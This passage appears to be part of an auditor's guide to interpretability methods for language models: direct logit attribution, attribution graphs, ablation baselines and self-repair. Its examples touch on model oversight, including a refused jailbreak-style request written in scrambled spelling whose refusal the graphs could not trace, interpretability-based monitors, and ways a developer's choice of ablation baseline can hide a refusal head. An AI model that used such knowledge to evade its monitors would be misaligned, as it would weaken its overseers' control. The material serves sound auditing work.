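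### A case where the scores agreed

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) got a more reassuring result. They gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They found that the last four MLP layers were mostly responsible for favouring later years. They measured each part's contribution by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, which gives raw scores without applying even a frozen normalisation scale.

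Because the missing normalisation could have distorted these scores, they checked them against direct effects. For each of the three most important neurons in one MLP layer, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence whose start year ended in 01, then recomputed the final normalisation. The neurons raised and lowered the logits of the same years as before, and only the size of the effects differed. The same was true for the sum of the top ten neurons. Patching those ten together produced the same pattern as summing their separate direct effects, which suggests that the normalisation scale hardly changed.

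The greater-than check is consistent with the 49% error. Hanna and colleagues changed single neurons, which are usually a small part of the stream, and replaced each output with one from a very similar sentence. Baroni and colleagues removed the whole output of a head, which changes the stream more. The greater-than check also looked at the pattern of scores across years. A shared divisor changes the magnitudes of the scores, which the 49% error measures, but not their pattern. Hanna and colleagues also chose neurons for their strong effect on the task, so the check covered the components for which a frozen score is most likely to be right.

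### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the head-by-head comparison on a larger or more recent model, although freezing is still normal practice. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026), for example, freezes every RMSNorm to trace words back to sound and images, and attribution graphs also depend on freezing.

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta made the closest measurement, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how the logit difference between the two answers changed. They split each change into a part that would remain with the final scale frozen and a part due to rescaling. The rescaling part was 6.0–16.2% as large as the frozen part. It opposed the frozen part in about half of cases, so it doesn't consistently shift scores in one direction. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters,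 it showed no clear trend with size.

These percentages are well below 49%, but the experiments differ too much to show that newer models have smaller errors. Deleting a sentence changes the whole computation, whereas a direct effect isolates one component. Chlenski and colleagues also used a logit difference instead of a single logit.

In newer models, an auditor also has to check that the analyst froze every normalisation step that applies. The open models OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalise the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that a split by head that skipped this step had a reconstruction ratio of 3.05, where 1 would be exact. Including the step brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama-3.1 has no such step, and its ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

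A component in these models can also score zero because it acts through later layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) applied direct logit attribution to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that made sign errors in mathematics. Some late heads in Gemma scored zero, but on one of the two tasks, disabling them still changed the model's preference for the wrong sign. These heads acted through later MLP layers, and a measure of direct effect would miss this influence too.

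### When a ranking is enough

An auditor who only needs to decide which components to test next can usually work from a ranking. Direct logit attribution provides one from a single run, and within a prompt even raw scores give the same order. The ranking will still miss components like C, which change the scale a lot but score near zero, so the auditor should look for them separately.

The size of the error matters when a claim includes a number, compares prompts or uses a cut-off. If a developer reports that certain heads supply 80% of a refusal, the auditor should ask which formula produced the figure. In the worked example, A supplies 75% of the output by direct logit attribution. Its direct effect is 66% of the output but 167% of the sum of all direct effects, so a percentage of direct effects is hard to interpret.

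Computing the direct effect takes little extra work, since an auditor who has stored each component's output doesn't need to run the model again. The calculation is especially worthwhile when a developer claims that a component does nothing. Even if the lender shows that the feature tracking an applicant's sex has a direct logit attribution of zero, the feature could still make the model more or less sure of its recommendation, and so change how many applicants clear a fixed threshold.

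## What do attribution graphs show when attention is frozen too?

Direct logit attribution gives no credit to a component that affects the output only through later components, such as the duplicate token heads in the name task. An attribution graph is a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt, meant to show these intermediate steps. Its nodes are input tokens, features and candidate outputs, and each arrow, or edge, has a number showing how much one node adds to another.

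Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Like DecompX and DePass, the method freezes every attention pattern and normalisation scale so that the contributions sum to the value being explained. But it also replaces the MLP layers with an imitation trained to be easier to interpret. The graph therefore describes a substitute model exactly, and the auditor needs to know how closely that substitute resembles the original.

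### Building a graph

The first step is to train the imitation, called a cross-layer transcoder. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder has far more units than the MLPs have neurons, and training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. These units are the features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ,

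feature activations: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

predicted MLP output: ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k up to and including ℓ

E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training minimises the gap between predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

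The second step is to build a copy of the model for one prompt, called the local replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the MLPs. At every layer and token position, the analyst adds a constant error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The third step is to freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, which leaves each feature's threshold as the only nonlinear operation.

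The fourth step is to compute the edges. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) eₜ, summed over layers ℓ from the source's layer to the last one before the target's

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a change in the stream at the source's position and layer affects the stream at the target's. The edge weight is the source's activation multiplied by how closely what it writes, after passing through the frozen network, aligns with what the target reads.

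To find the edges, the analyst backpropagates from eₜ, treating MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. The gradient then flows only through the residual stream and the frozen heads. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. If a source also affects the target through a third feature, that influence appears as a path of two edges.

Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and its output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the target's reading direction. If both are at the same token and only the residual stream connects them, the edge is 3. If the source is at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry its output to the target's token. If the attention weight is 0.4 and the head otherwise leaves the vector unchanged, the edge is 1.2. The graph records the 1.2 but doesn't show why the attention weight was 0.4.

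The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, so the graph is a chain of additive decompositions, one for each feature.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The analyst takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

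B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that pushes for it. Keeping 80% of the influence is therefore not the same as keeping 80% of the logit difference.

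One example from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote a D, an A and a G in the right places, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The researchers sorted the features into these groups by hand. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the method leaves out.

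### Why an exact match proves little

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model, because the error terms add whatever the features miss. Even a transcoder with random features would match exactly, since the error terms would make up the difference.

Even a transcoder with no error on the prompt could compute the right values through different steps than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into first-layer features that write to many later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model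 does build up the signal layer by layer, the graph's numbers still add up while its causal structure is wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Finding out whether the replacement model's mechanisms match the original's requires making the same change in both models and comparing the results.

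### How the graphs did in tests

The simplest test replaces the MLPs with features alone, without error terms, and recomputes attention and normalisation instead of freezing them. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

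Two other scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to nodes, weighted by each node's influence, that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The other 39% of the influence began in error terms, which nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on this prompt was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. These scores are for graphs before pruning, which lowers completeness. On an acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

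Neither score involves changing the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation sizes did.

The 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares only the sizes of effects, so a prediction could still count as a success if the graph implied that one feature would lower another but it raised it instead. The team also kept the attention patterns frozen during the ablations. They acknowledge that this means the direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced them. The experiment mainly tests the later steps in a chain, where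 one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded, layer by layer, to the same small change. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the responses gradually diverged in direction and diverged much more in size. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs better, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

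Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes are so inaccurate because the normalisation scales are frozen. With the scales frozen, nothing offsets a change that lengthens the residual stream, and this happens again at every layer. The 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small came from freezing the final scale alone. An auditor should therefore use the numbers on a long path to decide where to look, and not quote them as effect sizes.

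The case studies are more encouraging, though their tests were coarser. Given "36+59=", Haiku answers 95. In the graph, one set of features computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the other stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. But removing a feature often wasn't enough to change an output. The analysts usually had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a feature pushes the output in the expected direction, but they give little evidence of how much it contributes under normal conditions.

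### Where the graph misses the answer

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answered B. The graph traces this answer to features on the "B" in the question, which feed features that promote saying "B". This is accurate, since a head did copy the letter from there, but the graph omits an earlier step. The model had to work out that 1945 was the right year before it could attend to that option. The head could have copied any of the three letters, and the attention pattern, which the method treats as given, determined which one it copied.

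Further experiments revealed three features that were active on correct answers and played a crucial part. An auditor with only the graph would have concluded that the model said "B" because the prompt contained a "B".

Error terms caused the other failure. The team asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a malicious office macro that searches files for passwords, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no incoming edges, so the analysts couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, and the team notes that it was likely to do badly on text this unusual. Auditors most want explanations of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but these often use unusual text, on which the graphs may be least informative.

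A graph also contains only active features, but sometimes an inactive feature explains the output. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, an analyst needs to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. An auditor who wants to know why a model failed to refuse would need a similar pair of prompts.

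### Explaining the attention pattern

Four months later, the same group published a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split up the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax turns the scores into weights. The score is a product of the streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

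score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

The features at the attending position have activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, those at the position it might attend to have activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, and W is a matrix the head learned. Each score has one term for every pair of features, so 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms. The analyst sorts them by size and reads the largest.

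The analyst also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. A transcoder edge can pass through chains of heads across many layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream as a sum of features. They placed one at every layer, so each edge spans a single layer and each head's share of it is easy to calculate. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for very small changes on that particular prompt.

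This method gives a better explanation of how the model answers the multiple-choice question. The heads that carried the "B" forward had high attention scores because of "correct answer" features on option B. These heads always attended somewhat to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the team weakened these features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, only within the attention calculation, the model's answer shifted.

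They ran a similar test on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the model should repeat "Sally". Suppressing the features for names of aunts and uncles on the first "Sally" made the model suggest other typical names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads compensate for the intervention. If so, tests that freeze attention, including the one behind the 0.72, probably overstate the effect a change would have when the model runs freely.

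The repair is incomplete because each attention weight depends on how one score compares with the others. A head may attend to option B because B's score is high or because something has lowered the scores of A and C. The method can list the terms that make up every score, but the analyst still has to find the important negative ones by hand.

### Replications and a test on image models

Outside groups can now build these graphs for open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, published a joint account of the replications. One public library, Circuit Tracer, supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the account. The groups reproduced many of the original findings but met the same obstacles. In many cases, error terms were too common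 for anyone to trace the important steps.

The account adds two problems. First, a graph traces one run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Second, transcoders can break up structure that the model uses. Other research has found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead contain lookup features, each for certain combinations of inputs. Both descriptions may predict the same answer to a given sum, but they could predict different behavior on sums unlike those the transcoder was trained on.

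In a GPT-2 experiment from the same account, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further so that the model's predictions with the transcoders in place would be closer to the original model's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. This means that slightly less of the substitute's computation could be traced through features, even though its output matched the original's more closely.

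Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to image generators. They worked mainly with FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps (four here). They built the graphs in much the same way as for language models, but each graph explains one feature, such as one for red regions, at one step rather than the whole picture.

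They checked the graphs by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. Across 30 targets, the rank correlation was 0.658 with up to 500 backward passes per graph and 0.691 with up to 1,500. These correlations are close to the 0.72 from Anthropic's research model, which is a very different kind of network. But coverage was poor for target features in the image part of the model, where other features accounted for 46% of the target's input and error terms for 30%. For target features in the text part, other features accounted for 84%.

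Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph finds better targets for intervention than simpler methods do, a question few other studies of these graphs have addressed. The model tends to give familiar objects their usual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. They suppressed the feature for red along with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. A blinded annotator judged 240 images for each method.

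| How they chose the three companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour more often than co-activation, a simple count of which features fire together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph also did less damage to the objects. It was useful here, but co-activation came close. An auditor who receives a graph as evidence could ask for a comparison with co-activation.

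### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the goal attribution graphs were built to serve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by decomposing the networks into components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and explain what caused them. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult.

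By contrast, Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward a truthful description. As with transcoders, then, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation is correct, and the descriptions need separate checks.

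Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure progress on. External auditors can probably more realistically expect developers to give them a graph of one decision, with its gaps marked, than a full map of how a model reaches its decisions.

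In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence as showing that neurons are hopelessly tangled. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters without first training a second network to untangle them. If he is right, analysts could build graphs from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder or its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues tried using only the strongly active neurons, and these did worse than transcoders on all their measures of interpretability and coverage. Better ways of reading neurons might reverse that result, but a graph that froze attention would still trace the answer "B" to the letter in the question.

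## What does ablating a component measure?

Ablation is the usual name for removing a component in the sense used so far, by replacing its output with another value. Unlike direct logit attribution and attribution graphs, it lets everything downstream react, so it measures a total effect:

Ablation effect = Y(component writes a) − Y(component writes r, everything after it recomputed)

Here a is the component's own output on the prompt and r is the replacement value. The model always adds some vector at that point, even if it is all zeros, so no run shows the model without the component. Ablation measures the effect of replacing a with r, and a different r usually gives a different effect.

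In the three-component example, A writes (3, 0), B writes (1, 0), C writes (0, 4) and the output is 10. Suppose B comes after A and depends on what A writes, so that B's first entry is 1 + 0.5(3 − a), where a is A's first entry. The analyst might replace A's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, say (2, 0).

| A writes | B writes | Output | Total effect of A | Direct effect of A (B held at 1) |
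|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | | |
| (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 7.50 | 2.50 | 6.57 |
| (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 9.31 | 0.69 | 1.51 |

All four effects are correct, and the largest is nearly ten times the smallest. If a developer reports that a head "has an effect of 2.50", an auditor can't interpret the number without knowing the replacement value and what the developer held fixed.

### Five replacement values

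| Replacement value | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component wrote nothing? | Zero may be far from anything the component normally writes |
| Mean over a set of prompts | What if it wrote the same typical vector on every prompt? | The average of several different outputs may resemble none of them |
| Output on a random other prompt (resampling) | What if it responded to an unrelated text? | The other text's information conflicts with what the remaining components carry |
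| Output on a matched prompt (patching) | How much does it contribute to the difference between these two prompts? | Whatever the prompts share stays in place, so the test misses it |
| Optimal constant | How well could the model do with the best fixed value here? | The constant may do part of the component's job |

Resampling and mean ablation can give different effects even when they draw on the same prompts. Suppose A writes (−1, 0) on half of the other prompts and (5, 0) on the rest, so its mean is (2, 0). Resampling gives an effect of 3.68 with the first value and −1.04 with the second, or 1.32 on average, while mean ablation gives 0.69. Mean ablation also puts the model in a state it would not otherwise be in, because A doesn't write (2, 0) on any prompt.

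Zero is the easiest value to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary for the model. Later layers were trained on the component's usual output, and nothing in training made zero a neutral input for them. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study therefore treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete removal.

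The reference set, meaning the prompts used to compute the average, can determine the result of an ablation. Suppose a head pushes the model towards refusal on every harmful request. If an auditor replaces the head's output with its average over harmful requests, almost nothing changes, because the average pushes towards refusal too. Replacing it with the average over harmless requests removes the push. A developer could therefore make the same head look irrelevant or essential by choosing which prompts to average over.

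In some models, it hardly matters whether ablation replaces a component's activations with zero or with their mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for school maths problems. Performance dropped by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are close to zero in the first five, so the two replacements are nearly the same, but in GPT-2 the replacements often differ. A good deal of the evidence about ablation comes from GPT-2, where the choice matters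 more than usual.

The grammar study also shows why an ablation needs a control. Mean-ablating the units selected for their role in grammar lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the 7.88% loss might have come from disturbing any units at all.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's predictions. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, which is the loss the analyst wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The rest of the model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

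To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original's, averaged over a set of prompts. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and none of those does less than the best constant. They conclude that any extra damage from zeros, means or resampling must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no information about the prompt either.

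They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the name task. For each component, they measured how far ablating it moved the model's predictions.

| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of damage from this one (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
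| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. Matched prompts, which had the same wording but different names, came much closer to the best constant. They keep most of the context intact, so the replacement conflicts less with the other components. But someone has to construct each pair by hand, and for many behaviours no suitable matching prompt exists.

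The optimal constant can carry information about the task, even though it carries none about the individual prompt. If every prompt in the set calls for a refusal, the best constant for a refusal head pushes towards refusal, so the head appears unimportant. An auditor can avoid this by optimising the constant over a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

The constant also takes work to find. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the result on held-out prompts no longer improves. The analyst has to repeat this for every component and can't be sure of having found the best value. Because the method gives the smallest damage, a developer could use it to make a component seem unimportant, whereas zeroing usually makes the component seem more important.

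Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how far from normal a zero can be. They asked models whether factual statements were true, and paired each statement with a false version that differed only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they place any replacement v on a scale they call the dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

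A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its own value, 0 sets it to the midpoint of the pair, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −5 on the true statement, five times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value. On the false statement the dose is +5, which strengthens the signal for "false" fivefold. The analyst meant to remove the neuron's information, but in both cases inserted strong evidence that the statement is false. Setting the neuron to its mean is closer to neutral on average, but the dose is still large when the neuron's values on the two versions of a statement barely differ, because the formula divides by that difference.

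### Cutting one connection

An ordinary ablation changes what every later component receives from the ablated one, while path patching changes it for only one later component. The analyst puts the replacement value into that component's input, leaves the original output in place for all the others, and runs the rest of the model. Li and Janson describe the model as a graph in which each connection from one component to another is an edge that the analyst can ablate separately.

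In the worked example, A reaches the output by two connections, one direct and one through B. If the analyst hides A from B but leaves A's output in the final stream, B writes 2.5, the stream becomes (5.5, 4) and the output rises to 11.44. The connection through B therefore has an effect of −1.44. Cutting only the direct connection keeps B at 1 and gives the same direct effect as before, 6.57. Ablating A altogether gives a total effect of 2.50. This total doesn't show that A raises the output directly and lowers it through B. The effects of the two connections also don't add up to the total, because the normalisation scale depends on both.

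Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made this kind of cut on the name task. They studied "retrieval heads", which copy the right name to the output much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they zeroed these heads entirely, certain backup heads contributed more to the right answer. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' inputs, the backups' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. This suggests that the backups respond to changes elsewhere in the model rather than directly to the retrieval heads' output.

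### Restoring a component

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient, so the two can give very different numbers. Suppose that in the worked example A and B both write zero, which leaves an output of 0. Restoring A alone brings the output to 8.49, or 85% of the original. But removing A from the intact model lowers the output by only 2.50, or 25%, because B compensates for much of the loss. When one component can do another's work, restoration can overstate a component's contribution and removal can understate it.

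The results of restoring components also depend on how the analyst damaged the run. Causal tracing, a well-known restoration method, takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, and tests which components bring back the right answer when restored. Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with an optimised constant instead of noise. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

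They then restored attention at the last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, but with noise no group recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Using noise gave small amounts of credit to layers that probably matter little, so an auditor relying on it would have had a less precise idea of where to look.

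### How the rest of the model offsets a loss

Zeroing A costs 2.50 in the worked example, though its direct logit attribution is 7.5. The difference comes from two kinds of self-repair. B writes 1.5 more than before, which is worth 3.75 at the original normalisation scale. The scale then shrinks because the stream is shorter, and this adds another 1.25. Gupta and colleagues use the same accounting for real models:

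Loss at the output = direct contribution removed − repair by other components − repair by normalisation

For A, that is 2.50 = 7.50 − 3.75 − 1.25.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured how common self-repair is on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, it resampled one attention head at a time over a million tokens and recorded the logit of the correct next token. For many heads, including some in the last layer, the logit fell by less than the head's direct contribution. The same happened in several other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. But the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for a single head, and was sometimes larger than the original contribution. An auditor therefore can't correct an ablation result by adding a fixed amount for self-repair.

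The same study estimates that normalisation alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. It advises treating this figure as rough, because it depends on counting only the tokens where the head mattered most and on limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

Removing a helpful head can even raise the output, because a smaller scale amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.15 to it. If removing the head shrinks the scale enough to enlarge everything else by 2%, the remaining 9.85 becomes about 10.05.

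This happens in Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation comes after the heads of the last layer. When the researchers zeroed one of these heads, the correct token's logit often went up on tokens where the head had contributed positively. On the tokens where another head in that layer contributed most, zeroing it always shrank the normalisation scale, while replacing its output with the mean did so on 98.75% of them and resampling did so on 90.66%. The researchers suggest avoiding zeros or freezing the normalisation during the ablation. Freezing removes this kind of repair but, as with any frozen score, the result measures something different.

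Some of the remaining repair comes from later neurons that normally erase part of the head's output and erase less when the head is ablated. In four models, the study found that a few such neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

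### Is repair a reaction?

"Self-repair" suggests that the model detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposing component was there all along and that an ablation merely releases it. To test this, they varied the dose to one or two neurons that together carry just over half of the true-or-false verdict in each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. If a backup switches on only when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always opposes the signal, its contribution should change in a straight line:

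Contribution of a later unit = constant + slope × dose

B in the worked example behaves like this, writing 0.5 less for every 1 that A writes, whether or not anyone intervenes on A. Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for 68 of the 81 later units they tested. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

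The evidence for a straight line is good within the range of normal activations, but the experiment doesn't show that this explains self-repair in general. It covers one task, and the researchers selected the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures don't really conflict, because swapping one neuron's value for its value on a nearly identical sentence need not shorten the residual stream vector, while removing a head's whole output usually does.

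Other work also finds opposition between layers in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, most strongly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing that output sometimes made the next layer write in the removed layer's direction instead, partly replacing what was missing. The researchers caution that such a large change may trigger other mechanisms. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so a repair measured there may not carry over to newer models.

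The repair also seems to depend on what the analyst removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that were unrelated to what the block computed. It concludes that the repair depends on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

### Larger models repaired less

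Gupta and colleagues measured how repair changes with model size in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed enough retrieval heads from each model to cut direct support for the right name by about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the test while holding the repairing heads at their original outputs. The repairing heads included backup heads, which begin to contribute more, and copy-suppression heads, which normally suppress the name the model is about to predict and do so less when support for it weakens.

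| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with the repairing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
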